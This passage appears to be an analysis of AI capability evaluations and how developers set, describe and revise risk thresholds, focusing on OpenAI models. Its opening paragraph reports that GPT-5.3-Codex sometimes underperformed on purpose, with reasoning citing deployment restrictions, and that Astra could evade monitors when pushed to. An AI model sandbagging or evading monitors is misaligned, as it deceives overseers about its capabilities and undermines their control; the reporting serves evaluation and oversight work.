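Models may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Astra could underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, but only in tests where OpenAI had pushed it to evade them.

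OpenAI's main safeguards against scores that understate a model's capability are to count refusals as successes, test versions of the model without refusal training, and bring in outside testers. These work better for refusals than for deliberate mistakes, which look the same as honest ones. Developers also have some incentive to report that a model has crossed a threshold, since announcing the first Critical model would advertise its power. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though the evidence would have allowed a lower classification. This suggests that developers don't always try to stay below a threshold, but the evidence comes from one company, and the classification did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model.

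Companies can also revise thresholds without attracting much notice. They have to replace tests that become saturated, and OpenAI openly lists the ones it has retired. But each replacement changes what "High" or "Critical" means in practice, even if the policy's wording stays the same. The description of a threshold can change too. In February 2026, OpenAI called 54% on ProtocolQA the experts' consensus score, and in September it called the same figure the score of an 80th-percentile expert. Both descriptions could be correct, but they suggest different reasons for setting the threshold at 54%.

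A developer can make such changes easier to follow by running the old and new tests on the same model before dropping the old ones. OpenAI did this for the two biological tests it is retiring, and Astra scored below the required level on both the old and new tests. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reported no final results for the puzzles and CVE-Bench, so readers can't compare Astra directly with the model that first counted as High.
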